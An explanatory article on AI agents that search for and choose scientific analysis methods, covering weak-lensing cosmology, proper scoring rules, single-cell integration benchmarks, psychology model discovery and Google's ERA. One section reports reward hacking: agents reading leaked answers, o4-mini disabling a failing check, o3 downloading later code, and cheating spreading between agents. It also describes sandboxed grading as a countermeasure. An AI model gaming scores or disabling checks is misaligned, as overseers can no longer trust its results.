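# Using AI agents to propose and select scientific analysis methods, and how far to trust their choices

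## What it means to let an AI agent choose the analysis method

An analysis method is the series of steps that turns raw data into a scientific result. Designing one means choosing which data to keep, how to summarise them, which model to fit and how to state the uncertainty. Specialists have long done this by hand, often over years. Since about 2025, some have given part of the work to AI agents, which are language models that can read files, write and run code, see the output and decide what to do next. Given a dataset and an instruction, an agent can code many candidate methods, run them and return one. How far to trust that method depends above all on whether it could be tested against a known answer.

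### One measurement, done by hand

One example is the density of matter in the universe, Ωm, which cosmologists express as a fraction of the density at which space is flat. Its value is near 0.3. Most matter is dark, so nobody can photograph it, but its gravity bends the light of the galaxies behind it and distorts their images. This effect, weak gravitational lensing, changes a galaxy's apparent shape by about one percent. Galaxies' shapes differ from one another by far more than that, so cosmologists have to look for a common pattern across millions of them.

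Abbott, Aguena and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* with about 140 million galaxies from an eighth of the sky, and they spend much of the paper justifying their choices. Exploding stars and black holes blow gas around, which changes how matter clumps on small scales, and simulations disagree about how much. The team therefore discarded the small-scale data, keeping 267 or 282 of 400 data points depending on another setting. They required that the strongest or weakest plausible outflows shift the main result by less than half its error bar. Validating that one cut took about 30 long sampling runs, according to the companion paper on the modelling, also titled *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (2026).

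Neighbouring galaxies also tend to line up because the same local gravity acts on them, and this alignment looks like lensing. The team had little evidence beforehand for choosing between two models of the alignment, so they ran both. The simpler model gave Ωm = 0.332 and the more flexible one 0.321, a small gap next to error bars of about 0.04. Lensing gives a better measurement of S8, which combines the amount of matter with how strongly it clumps. The choice of alignment and outflow model can move S8 by up to one error bar. To avoid favouring choices that gave a welcome answer, the team tested the analysis on disguised data and looked at the real measurement only after it passed.

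Equally careful teams choose different methods. In *DES Y3 + KiDS-1000*, Abbott, Aguena and colleagues (2023) pooled earlier data from the Dark Energy Survey and a rival, the Kilo-Degree Survey. They described where the two teams' methods differed and judged the reasons on each side sound. The teams had separately published S8 values of 0.772 and 0.759, but the joint analysis, with one agreed set of choices, gave 0.790. Pooling would ordinarily give a value between the two, so the new choices probably account for much of the rise, though the rise is within about one or two error bars.

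### The statistics behind the number

The whole chain from telescope images to "0.332" is an analysis pipeline. Its last stretch, which takes the measured pattern of distortions and returns an estimate with an uncertainty, is the inference procedure. The Dark Energy Survey's procedure uses Bayes' rule:

p(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ) × p(θ)

θ is the list of unknowns. The prior, p(θ), describes which values the team considered possible before seeing the data; for Ωm, they allowed values from 0.1 to 0.6. The middle term, the likelihood, is the probability of the measured data if those values were true. Multiplying the two gives the posterior, the probability distribution over the unknowns given the data. Under the simpler alignment model, the posterior for Ωm has a mean of 0.332, with 68% of its probability between 0.288 and 0.367.

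The list θ has 19 parameters under the simpler alignment model and 21 under the flexible one. Only six describe the universe. The others, such as the strength of alignment and the errors in galaxy distances, are nuisance parameters, which affect the data but are not what the survey was meant to measure. The procedure averages over all their possible values, weighted by probability, which widens the final error bar.

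A p-value is the probability, if a stated hypothesis were true, of getting data at least as far from the hypothesis as those observed. For the fit of standard cosmology to their data, Abbott and colleagues report a p-value of 0.06 under the simpler alignment model and 0.13 under the flexible one. If standard cosmology and the simpler alignment model were exactly right, about six surveys in a hundred would still fit at least this badly by chance.

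### The same job with the answer known

Nobody can look up the true value of Ωm for the real universe, but in a simulation the researcher sets it. *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (Dai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a 2025 competition that used such simulations. The organisers simulated 101 universes with different values of Ωm and S8 and made 256 lensing maps of each, varying three nuisance parameters from map to map. For every test map, entrants had to estimate Ωm and S8 with error bars. The score used to rank their methods rewarded estimates close to the true values and error bars of the right size.

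The organisers also supplied baselines, existing methods for entrants to beat. Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026) explain the traditional one in an April paper of the same title that describes the challenge. This method reduces each map to a power spectrum, a list of how much structure the map has at each scale, compares that list with the average for each simulated universe, and then samples the posterior. It scored 4.58, and replacing the power spectrum with a small neural network raised the score to 8.68.

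When the true values are known, researchers can check a method's coverage, which is how often its stated interval contains the true value. A one-standard-deviation interval should contain it about 68% of the time. Dai and colleagues measured coverage between 64.5% and 72.3% among the leading entries. The Dark Energy Survey team can run this check only on simulated skies.

One of those entries came from a group of cosmologists, most of them at Cambridge, who used a system of cooperating agents called Cmbagent, along with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Allys, Bolliet and colleagues reproduce the prompts in their slides on the entry. The first prompt told the system to find and train a neural network that maximised the score, and supplied example code and notes on earlier attempts. The agents produced an ensemble of large networks that scored 10.5. The humans then steered them towards smaller networks,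 which reached 11.02. Next, the humans remarked that the sampling step might not be the best choice and asked for an alternative. GPT-5 suggested evaluating the likelihood on a fixed grid of parameter values. With the same type of network, this change to the inference procedure alone raised the score to 11.42. A further round with Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a new network design and a score of 11.72.

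*Competing with AI Scientists* (Borrett, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that fully autonomous exploration at first fell short of expert level, and that human intervention brought first place. Both language models date from 2025, so the amount of help they needed is weak evidence of how much current models need.

First place also depended on the test data. The organisers ranked the leading entries on held-out data, which are maps kept back from the search and used only to judge its result. Cmbagent's entry won on 6,000 new maps of the same 101 universes used in training, but missed the top three on 4,020 maps of ten universes that no entrant had seen. The method was partly overfitted to the training universes.

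### When nobody knows the answer

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase "scorable task" for work like the challenge, where a number measures how good a program is. The true answer can come from a simulation or from later events. For example, a forecast of hospital admissions can be scored once the admissions have happened. But much of science consists of running one analysis on one real dataset whose true answer is never known, so an agent's choice of method can't be checked this way.

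*Beyond AI as Assistants* (Xu and Borrett, 2026) describes a system for each situation. The work is preliminary and doesn't name the language model used. CMBEvolve rewrites code to raise a score. Xu and Borrett gave it the second task of the lensing challenge, spotting maps that do not match the training simulations, and its score rose during the search. CosmoEvolve, a simulated laboratory with a supervising agent and several student agents, received public maps from the Atacama Cosmology Telescope and no goal. It compared maps taken at different frequencies and produced a write-up with "scale-cut recommendations" in its title and reference limits at multipoles 1,200 and 1,500. (A higher multipole means finer detail on the sky.) The telescope team's own analysis, which rests on far more testing and on models of foreground light, supports using multipoles up to about 5,000. CosmoEvolve had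 no score that could have revealed this gap. Members of the telescope team objected to how the first version of the paper framed the result, and Xu and Borrett now warn readers that the limits are not recommendations.

A statistical criterion also cannot simply replace a known correct answer, because criteria can disagree. In the Dark Energy Survey analysis, the flexible alignment model has the higher p-value, but the Bayesian evidence, which penalises unnecessary flexibility, favours the simpler model. An agent told to pick "the better model" could defend either.

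The boundary can also fall within a single project. A method that wins on simulations will eventually be applied to real observations, where its score is only as reliable as the simulator. Dai and colleagues say that their competition leaves out several effects, including the alignment of neighbouring galaxies, which is one of the modelling choices that change the S8 value measured from the real survey. A high score in the challenge is therefore good evidence that a method extracts information from maps of this kind, but no evidence about which alignment model to use.

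Outside physics, the agent's choice is often less visible. The political scientist Pepinsky (2026), in *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, how education relates to political participation. The agent loads and cleans the data, then runs whatever regression the researcher specifies. If the researcher specifies none, "it will guess, usually correctly". With real data, "correctly" can only mean that a competent colleague would accept the regression model, and that colleague may accept several different ones.

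Choosing an analysis after looking at the data also changes what a p-value means. When there is no effect, a valid p-value falls below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, but this guarantee assumes the analysis was fixed in advance. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gives the example of an agent that investigates whether a higher minimum wage affects employment and can study either teenagers or adults. If there is no true effect in either group, the two tests are independent, and the agent reports whichever result looks stronger, the chance of a "significant" finding is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. With twenty such groups to pick from, it would be 64%. An agent can break the guarantee without intending to, just by inspecting the data before settling on an analysis.

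### Where automated method search came from

Scientists have used machine learning in their pipelines for decades, while designing the rest of the pipeline themselves. Particle physicists began using neural networks to classify collision events as early as 1988, according to *AI Agents, Language, Deep Learning and the Next Revolution in Science* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

Attempts to automate the design are about as old. In genetic programming, which John Koza developed around 1990, a computer generates a population of small random programs, scores them, keeps the better ones and makes new ones by swapping or altering pieces. This can find short formulas, but most random changes to a long program break it. Automated machine learning, which spread in the 2010s, avoided this problem. People listed the models and settings, and software looked for the best combination, so it could not return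 anything they hadn't listed.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in December 2023, kept the evolutionary loop but had a language model write the changes. It evolved one function in a program and left the rest as people had written it. In May 2025, the same company's AlphaEvolve extended this to whole files of code. Around the same time, *The AI Cosmologist I* (Moss, 2025) distinguished an agent system from older automated machine learning by the system's ability to write complete programs, handle its own errors and build new approaches from earlier results.

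A language model's changes to code usually run, because it has learned from a great deal of working code. It also draws on published ideas. For example, the grid method that GPT-5 proposed to the Cmbagent team came with a covariance estimator in a style long established in statistics. Aygün and colleagues deliberately supply such ideas through their system, ERA, which adds summaries of papers, textbooks or search results to the model's instructions and uses tree search to decide which program to develop further. ERA produced a strong implementation of TabVI, a published method that had no public code.

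All these search systems need a score. AI began choosing methods for problems with no known answer through general coding agents, which do not need one. Gunsilius and colleagues date the first such agents to around 2023 and their wide use to early 2025, when Claude Code appeared.

### How many researchers use agents

The best figures on how many researchers use coding agents come from social science. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (Lyttelton, Massenkoff and Wilmers, 2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. It found that 81% had tried generative AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. That share was 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists and 6% in public health. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs were regular users, more than double the share among tenured professors.

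These numbers could be too high or too low. The researchers recruited respondents by offering access to paid accounts from Anthropic, which sells the most popular of these agents, and the offer probably attracted people who were already interested. But the question covered only command-line tools, so it missed anyone who used agents solely through a desktop application. The survey is also nine months old, and the market is growing fast. Gunsilius and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that annualised spending on AI coding applications reached $34 billion by September 2026, up from about $4.4 billion in 2025. Most of that spending is unrelated to science, but the growth suggests that the current share is higher than 20%.

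In the survey, 97% of regular agent users had AI write code for quantitative analysis. The published results do not separate users who tell the agent which model to fit from those who let it choose.

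## Choosing the score that ranks the candidate methods

An agent searching for a method keeps any change that raises the score, even if it makes the method worse in ways the score doesn't measure. Specialists who design a method by hand catch many such problems, because they look at plots and know roughly what a sensible result looks like. An agent can run hundreds of candidate methods before anyone looks at one, so most of the specialist's judgement has to be built into the score before the search starts.

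### Estimates with error bars

In the weak-lensing challenge, Dai and colleagues computed the following quantity for each map's estimates of Ωm and S8 and added the two results:

(estimate − truth)² / σ² + log σ² + 1,000 × (estimate − truth)²

Here σ is the stated one-standard-deviation error bar. The score is the negative of the average over all maps, so higher is better. The first term compares each miss with the stated error bar, so a large miss lowers the score only a little if the error bar was also large. On its own, this term would reward excessively wide error bars, so the log σ² term lowers the score as σ grows.

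Suppose that a method's estimates really scatter around the truth with spread s. The squared error then averages s², and the first two terms average s²/σ² + log σ². That sum is lowest when σ equals s:

| Stated error bar | s²/σ² | log σ², compared with log s² | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| s/2 | 4 | −1.39 | 1.61 |
| s | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2s | 0.25 | +1.39 | 0.64 |

Statisticians call a score "proper" if a method does best, on average, by reporting its true uncertainty. This score is proper for the size of the error bar, and it penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. The penalty for error bars half the right size is two and a half times the penalty for error bars twice the right size.

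Small mistakes lower the score very little, though. Error bars that are 10% too narrow reduce it by only about 0.05 for both parameters together, while the Cmbagent team's last change of network design raised it by 0.30. Yet those narrower error bars cut coverage from 68% to 63%. A search could easily accept a design that sharpens the estimates but makes the error bars slightly less accurate, so it makes sense to report coverage beside the score, as Dai and colleagues do.

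The extra squared-error term doesn't depend on σ, so it doesn't change which error bar is best. It penalizes large misses more heavily, with a penalty of 0.1 for an error of 0.01 and 0.9 for an error of 0.03. Because lensing measures Ωm less well than S8, most of this penalty probably comes from errors in Ωm. Dai and colleagues note that dividing each error by the parameter's allowed range would reduce the imbalance. The score also assumes that the posterior is bell-shaped and the two parameters are uncorrelated. Dai and colleagues expected both to be roughly true, but a method that recovered the posterior's exact shape would get no credit for it.

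A method doesn't have to train on the score used to judge it. One of the organisers' baselines trained a network directly on the score's first two terms and got 8.52, slightly less than the 8.68 of another baseline, which trained its network on plain squared error. Shubhojit Naskar, one of the winners, kept all three terms when training but changed their weights, for example to 1 for error over variance, 2 for log variance and 0 for the extra penalty. The entry's score rose from 9.82 to as much as 11.61. On their own, those weights would favour error bars about 30% too narrow, which would contain the truth only 52% of the time. The measured coverage was about 66%, so something else in the method, perhaps the averaging of five networks, must have compensated. The changed weights did no harm because the final output was judged with a proper score.

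### Forecasts given as ranges

Epidemiologists often give their forecasts as ranges. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention coordinates, collects weekly forecasts of hospital admissions for 52 states and territories. The hub ranks the forecasts by the weighted interval score, and Aygün and colleagues set their search system, ERA, to optimize that score.

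The building block is the interval score, where lower is better. It is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside:

width + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval)

α is the probability that the forecast leaves outside the interval. For an 80% interval α is 0.2, so the penalty is 10 for every admission by which the interval misses. Suppose that one team's 80% interval is 20 to 40, another's is 10 to 55, and 50 people are admitted. The narrow interval scores 20 + 10 × 10 = 120 and the wide one scores 45. Had 30 people been admitted, the scores would have been 20 and 45, and the narrow interval would have won.

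Because of the factor of 10, reporting an honest 80% interval gives the best expected score. Raising the top of the interval by one admission always adds one penalty point, and removes ten whenever the outcome lies above the new top. This lowers the expected penalty only while the chance of such an outcome is above 10%, so the top should sit at the 90th percentile, which is where the top of an 80% interval belongs.

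The hub requires 23 quantiles, which form 11 intervals and a median. The weighted interval score multiplies each interval's score by α/2, adds half the median's absolute error and divides the total by 11.5. The α/2 weights keep the widest intervals, which have the largest penalties, from dominating the total.

Doubling the size of a miss doubles the penalty in the interval score but quadruples it in the lensing score, so a few bad cases are more likely to decide a ranking in the lensing challenge. The interval score measures errors in admissions, so a forecast that is 10% wrong in California adds far more to the national average than one that is 10% wrong in Wyoming. An agent that minimises this average therefore gains little by improving its forecasts for small states. Someone forecasting for Wyoming would do better to take logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring them, which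 makes proportional errors comparable across states.

### Averages over many metrics

In some fields, no single formula measures what researchers want. Biologists who measure gene activity in individual cells often need to combine data from many laboratories, whose equipment and protocols introduce differences known as batch effects. Integration methods try to remove batch effects while keeping real differences, such as those between cell types. A method could achieve the first goal perfectly by shuffling all the cells, or the second by leaving the data unchanged, so benchmarks average metrics that reward mixing the batches with metrics that reward keeping cell types apart.

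The benchmark that Aygün and colleagues used, OpenProblems, has 13 metrics and six datasets, and the overall score is the mean of the 78 results. A gain on one metric therefore offsets an equal loss on any other, which probably suits no particular study. A biologist looking for a rare cell type, for example, would accept much weaker removal of batch effects to keep that type separate. A method can even fall from a perfect 1 to 0 on one metric in one dataset and keep the same overall score by gaining 0.013 on each of the other 77 results. A metric that can't be computed counts as 0, and so does any result worse than the benchmark's weakest negative control, which is a deliberately useless method, so a result that has fallen that far can get worse without lowering the overall score.

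A more serious problem arises when one of the metrics is wrong. Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, examined one of the most common. For each cell, the silhouette compares a, the average distance to cells in its own group, with b, the average distance to cells in the nearest other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

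A score near 1 means that the groups are well separated, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. Statisticians designed the score to help choose how many clusters to divide a dataset into. Biologists also use it to measure the removal of batch effects. They treat the batches as the groups, usually within one cell type, and count values near 0 as good.

But the formula uses only the nearest other group. Suppose four samples of one cell type form two pairs that are far apart, and the samples within each pair overlap. Every sample then overlaps with its nearest neighbour, so the metric is almost perfect even though a large batch effect remains. In Rautenstrauch and Ohler's simulated example, data with a strong batch effect and data with none both scored 0.98, while data with a mild effect scored 0.96. The fault also appears in real data. On an atlas of human breast cells, the metric ranked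 the integrations in reverse order. On a lung atlas it ranked them correctly, though the scores were close together.

By one count, silhouette-based scores for batch removal appear in 66 papers in Nature Portfolio journals alone. An agent that maximises an average containing such a score could raise that average by merging samples in pairs, and its code would look like that of a normal integration method.

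Rautenstrauch and Ohler propose a corrected version, BRAS, which uses the distance to all the other batches. The package scib-metrics has included it since version 0.5.5. Rautenstrauch and Ohler also recommend combining a measure of how well batches mix among each cell's neighbours with a measure of whether clusters still match the known cell types. The choice of metrics remains unsettled. Myradov, Houdjedj and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Batch Integration Metrics and sBEE* that each existing metric captures only part of integration quality, and they propose another.

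The test that revealed the silhouette's flaws would work on most scores. Rautenstrauch and Ohler took versions of the same data that ranged from unintegrated to well integrated, and checked whether each metric ranked them in the right order. Before an agent search, researchers can do the same with a few deliberately good and bad methods. It also helps to set a minimum for anything the study must preserve and let the agent maximise the rest, since an average allows gains on one measure to offset any loss on another.

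### Predictive fit when nobody knows the truth

Psychologists can judge a model of how people think by how well it predicts what people do, even though they can't look up the correct model. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-Psych, which ranks models this way. The system's agents write theories of behaviour as programs and run online experiments to test them.

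One of its three subjects was the reference game, in which a participant sees several figures, some with glasses or a hat, and has to guess which one a speaker means by "glasses". Each model assigns a probability to every possible answer. The score, expected log pointwise predictive density (ELPD), estimates how well a model would predict answers it was not fitted to. The answers must be new because extra parameters nearly always improve the fit to old ones. ELPD adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the answers people chose. An answer given a probability of 80% adds −0.22, one given 50% adds −0.69, and one given 1% adds −4.61, so a model is penalized heavily for nearly ruling out an answer that people choose.

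In each round, a critic agent looked for patterns in the human answers that the best model failed to reproduce, and theorist agents wrote new models in response. The software discarded models that trailed the leader by at least two standard errors. The next experiment used the displays on which the surviving models disagreed most. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the reference games, and Claude Opus 5.5 handled the other two tasks: judging which coin sequence looks more random and guessing which numbers belong to a hidden category. In all three tasks, the system found models that predicted people's answers better than the models it started from.

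The best score from a long search usually owes a little to luck, so it is probably too high. Prystawski and colleagues dealt with this in the reference games by preregistering a retest on 1,108 participants, with all parameters fixed from earlier data. They compared the best model from each of three runs with the strongest starting model, which had itself come from an automated search of published data. Two of the three clearly beat the starting model (z = 5.64 and 2.66), but the third did not (z = 0.34).

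ELPD falls when a model includes parts that harm its predictions, but barely changes when it includes parts that do nothing. The best reference-game model had 17 parameters, while the starting models had at most seven. When the team removed the best model's mechanisms one at a time, the first five removals made almost no difference. One of those five mechanisms adjusted for black-and-white pictures, which the experiment didn't use. Further removals soon damaged the predictions, so a lot of the added complexity was useful. ELPD also can't show whether a model's mechanism resembles what happens in people's heads, since two different mechanisms can predict the same answers.

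Prystawski and colleagues tested whether their system could find a known mechanism. They generated artificial answers from a published model, hid that model from the system and ran the search. The system found models closer to the hidden one than any of the remaining starting models were. This is good evidence that the score and the search work together, at least for mechanisms like those tested. The researchers also report that in one run, a bug in the ELPD calculation dropped six of the eight surviving models before the second experiment. The run still produced a winner, so a good final score doesn't prove that the scoring code worked.

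Wahl, Schenk and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery*, rank models by the marginal likelihood instead:

p(data | model) = ∫ p(data | θ, model) p(θ) dθ

The marginal likelihood is the average probability of the data over all the parameter values that the prior allows, the same quantity as the Bayesian evidence in the Dark Energy Survey analysis. A flexible model could have produced many different datasets, so it usually gives less probability to the one observed. Wahl and colleagues criticise other search systems for relying on general-purpose distances, such as the squared difference between simulated and real data, which don't follow from any stated statistical aim.

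The score Wahl and colleagues use, the marginal likelihood, is sensitive to the prior. If a parameter could lie anywhere between 0 and 10 and the data place it near 3, widening the range to 0–20 halves the marginal likelihood but barely changes the fitted model's predictions. An agent that writes both the model and its prior could exploit this by narrowing the range around 3 after seeing the data. Researchers who use this score should fix the rules for priors before the search. For most simulators, nobody can calculate the likelihood exactly, so Wahl and colleagues estimate it with a pretrained neural network, whose errors can change the ranking.

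### Agents that raise the score without doing the task

Even a sound score can fail if the agent raises it without doing the work, which AI researchers call reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports December 2026 figures from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on how often agents cheated on ordinary tasks. Across 20 models, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 3.8 Flash also wrote the reference-game models, which makes the retest there more valuable, because participants gave those answers after the search had ended and no agent could have seen them.

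In late 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published examples from its own tests of older models. In one hacking exercise, some agents read the solution in a configuration file, where it had been left by mistake. Other agents satisfied the scoring program without solving the problem. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini was asked to fix a bug that made a check in the code fail, and it switched off the check instead.

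An agent could also game the score in data analysis. OpenProblems includes a positive control called "perfect embedding by celltype", which arranges the cells by their known types to show the best possible performance. An agent that could read the cell-type labels of the test data could write the same program and present it as an integration method.

The safest arrangement is to keep the true answers on a separate machine or user account. The agent gets the training data and the test inputs without their answers, and its code writes a file of predictions. A scoring program that the agent can't edit reads that file and returns only the score. The agent may see the scoring formula, as ERA's language model did, provided it can't change the copy used for grading. When agents in CAISI's tests edited the test files, the scoring system restored the originals before grading, so the edits had no effect.

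Evaluators should also search the agent's workspace for leaked answers, which can remain in configuration files, version histories, saved results or file names that contain the simulation's parameters. Agents can find answers online too. CAISI had allowed internet access so that agents could install software, and OpenAI's o3 used it to download a later version of the code it was supposed to repair. Installing the software beforehand and then cutting the connection prevents this. An agent can still exploit a bad scoring formula, so someone who knows the field should read the winning code.

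Instructions not to cheat help, but not enough. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that increasingly strict warnings reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5% in cybersecurity tests of 22 models.

Cheating can also spread through a search. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with six frontier models in which agents could see their teammates' submissions. When agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy, and 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% still cheated. Many search systems show the agent earlier high-scoring programs as examples to improve on, so a successful cheat is likely to be among them. Researchers who find one should delete it from the archive, along with every program derived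 from it, because a low score or a warning label would still leave it there for later agents to read.

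## Searching from a task description: single-cell data and epidemic forecasts

Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) starts from a written task description, some data and a scoring metric. A language model writes hundreds or thousands of programs for the task, and ERA returns the one that scores best. Aygün and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash for the main experiments. They released their results in September 2025 and published the paper in *Nature* in May 2026. That same month, *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026) announced a prototype for invited testers.

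Two of the test problems were integrating single-cell data and forecasting hospital admissions. *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (2025), a blog post by a developer who has built software for both, describes how much time goes into testing ideas, comparing methods and debugging, work that ERA automates.

### From prompt to score

Each round starts with a prompt that contains the task description and an earlier program with its score. In the COVID-19 study, the first program predicted the average of past admissions for every place and week. The language model writes a replacement, and ERA runs it in a sandbox, a closed environment where faulty code can't do damage. Separate software scores the output. ERA stores the new program whether or not it improved on the old one, then picks a program for the next round.

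The language model writes the code, but a formula determines which program it works on next, so the model has less freedom than in a general coding agent. Aygün and colleagues tried more elaborate arrangements of agents while developing ERA on 16 public data-science competitions, and this simple loop scored best overall. The COVID-19 prompt also barred the model from testing its own settings. The model could list settings to try, and the scoring software compared them.

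A single-cell program took about eight minutes to run on a graphics processor. A search of 500 programs took about seven hours, so many of them must have run at the same time. A COVID-19 program took just over a minute on an ordinary processor, and each COVID-19 search covered 2,000 programs. Scores usually stopped improving after 300 to 1,000 programs.

### Deciding which program to rewrite

Always rewriting the best program would be risky, because that program may have no room left for improvement. ERA therefore adds a bonus for programs that it has explored less, and rewrites the program with the highest total:

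rank score + c × (1/n) × √N / (1 + V)

Here n is the number of programs so far. V is a program's visit count, which is one plus the number of programs descended from it. N is the sum of all the visit counts. The constant c sets the strength of the bonus, and Aygün and colleagues found that 1 worked well.

The rank score depends only on a program's place in the ranking. Using ranks lets the same c work for tasks whose scores have different units, but a program that beats the rest by a wide margin gets no more credit than one that barely wins.

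Suppose that ERA has written four programs in a chain: B is a rewrite of A, C of B, and D of C. The visit counts are 4, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 10, so the bonus is ¼ × √10 / (1 + V). Suppose also that B scores best, followed by D, C and A, and that rank scores run evenly from 0 to 1:

| Program | Rank score | Visits | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
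| C | 0.33 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| D | 0.67 | 1 | 0.40 | 1.06 |

ERA rewrites B. If the new program scores worse than D, B's lead over D narrows to 1.14 versus 1.11, so ERA rewrites B again. If that attempt also scores worse than D, D moves ahead, 1.13 to 1.11, and ERA rewrites D next, although B still has the best score. ERA never deletes a program, so it can return to B later.

The bonus shrinks as the collection grows. With 500 programs that are on average 20 rewrites away from the first one, a program that ERA has not yet rewritten gets a bonus of about 0.10, so it has to rank in roughly the top tenth to have a chance of being chosen for rewriting. Late in a search, ERA is therefore unlikely to return to a poor program that contains one good idea.

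### Supplying ideas from published methods

Aygün and colleagues ran separate searches from different starting ideas. To use a published method, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarize it from the paper as a short description with a list of steps, leaving out the method's name. They added this summary to ERA's prompt, and the language model wrote its own version of the method, which the search then improved.

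They also combined methods by having Gemini 2.5 Flash compare the best programs from two earlier searches and explain how their principles differed. A new search started from that explanation, with an instruction to build a hybrid from the best parts of both. Other ideas came from Google's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, and its AI co-scientist, which proposes hypotheses.

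A language model sometimes implements a different method from the one it was asked for. Experts read 33 of the single-cell programs and judged that 31 followed their instructions. Of the other two, one was supposed to implement LIGER but used ComBat, and one was supposed to implement Scanorama but called an existing package for yet another method. Researchers should check that a program implements the method they asked for before reporting that an improved version of that method won a search.

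### Integrating single-cell data

For the single-cell task, Aygün and colleagues kept the search data apart from the test data. They drew two separate samples of 20,000 cells from one human dataset outside the OpenProblems benchmark. ERA searched on the first sample. When they ran several searches for the same method, they used the second sample to choose among the winning programs. They then tested the chosen programs on the benchmark's six datasets, which contain 1.7 million cells.

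They tried 87 methods in all, and 40 scored higher than every published method on the public leaderboard as it stood in July 2025. Success depended a great deal on where the idea came from:

| Source of the idea | Methods tried | Beat the whole leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods, or no suggestion | 11 | 6 |
| Combinations of two of those methods | 55 | 29 |
| Deep Research | 9 | 4 |
| AI co-scientist | 12 | 1 |

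Published methods were a much better starting point than AI co-scientist's proposals, at least with these 2025 models. Of the 55 combinations, 24 outscored both methods they came from.

The best program scored 14% higher than ComBat, the best published method. The search that produced the program started with a summary of a different method, batch-balanced k-nearest neighbours (BBKNN). In uncorrected data, a cell's nearest neighbours tend to come from its own batch. BBKNN looks for neighbours in each batch separately and merges the lists, so that every cell has links to the other batches. ComBat instead adjusts the gene readings, by estimating how much each batch has shifted and stretched the readings for each gene and then reversing the change.

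ERA's program first applies ComBat, then reduces the corrected readings to 100 dimensions, finds each cell's ten nearest neighbours in every batch, and keeps the closest 50 overall. ComBat removes differences that affect a whole batch in the same way, and the neighbour step deals with the local differences that remain. The ComBat step first appeared in the 429th program, so a search that stopped after 400 programs would have missed it.

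Aygün and colleagues removed parts of the program to find out which step mattered, and ran each version three times. They also replaced ERA's neighbour-finding code with the standard BBKNN package. ComBat was critical with either one. A biologist could therefore probably get much of the gain by running ComBat before BBKNN, without using ERA's program.

The program returns both a corrected map of the cells and a graph of neighbours. According to comments in its code, some of the benchmark's metrics are calculated from the map and others from the graph. Part of the gain may therefore come from scoring ComBat's output on some metrics and BBKNN's on others, so a biologist who needs only the map or only the graph might benefit less. The metrics named in the prompts include a silhouette score for batch removal, a type of score that Rautenstrauch and Ohler found unreliable. But ERA's program equalled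 or beat published BBKNN on 11 of the 13 metrics, so a single faulty metric can't explain its advantage over that method.

The result also depended on luck. Aygün and colleagues ran three searches from the BBKNN summary, and only one arrived at the ComBat step. The worst search produced a program that completed 30 of the benchmark's 78 measurements. Programs that ran well on 20,000 cells sometimes ran out of memory or time on the full datasets, and the search did not penalize this. A scientist using such a system should run several searches and test the best program from each on a full-size dataset before choosing.

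Existing methods might also have done better with more carefully chosen settings. Aygün and colleagues checked this by tuning the published methods on the search data, and ERA still outperformed them. But they tried only five combinations per setting, or 25 for a method with five settings, while each ERA search tried 500 programs, so longer tuning might narrow the gap.

### Forecasting COVID-19 admissions after the fact

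The COVID-19 Forecast Hub combines forecasts from many expert teams into an official ensemble, which is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts. Aygün and colleagues tested ERA against that ensemble on the 2024–25 season, which they divided into 14 overlapping periods. For each period, ERA searched for a program that would have forecast the previous six weeks well, then used that program to forecast from each of the next three weekly dates.

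Over the season, ERA's forecasts had an average weighted interval score of 26, about 10% better than the ensemble's 29. They also beat every individual team in the comparison.

This comparison was retrospective, which gave ERA an advantage. Hospitals often report late or correct earlier figures, and the teams had to forecast from the numbers available that week. ERA used the figures as they stood on 1 May 2025, after many of the corrections. ERA also rebuilt eight of the other teams' models from short public descriptions, and six of the copies scored better than the originals, but some of that improvement may have come from the corrected data.

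Aygün and colleagues also report that 14 of about 50 strategies beat the official ensemble. Ten of the 14 combined two rebuilt models, two came from Deep Research, one came from AI co-scientist, and one was a single rebuilt model. Nine of the generated programs did worse than the hub's simple baseline.

They judged the strategies on only three forecast dates: 5, 12 and 19 April 2025. With four weekly horizons and 52 states and territories, that makes 624 forecasts per strategy, but forecasts made in the same few weeks tend to be wrong in the same direction. On those dates the best combination scored 11.63 and the ensemble 12.85. The ERA forecasts that had beaten the ensemble over the whole season did worse than it here, scoring 14.39. Three dates are too few to show which strategy is best.

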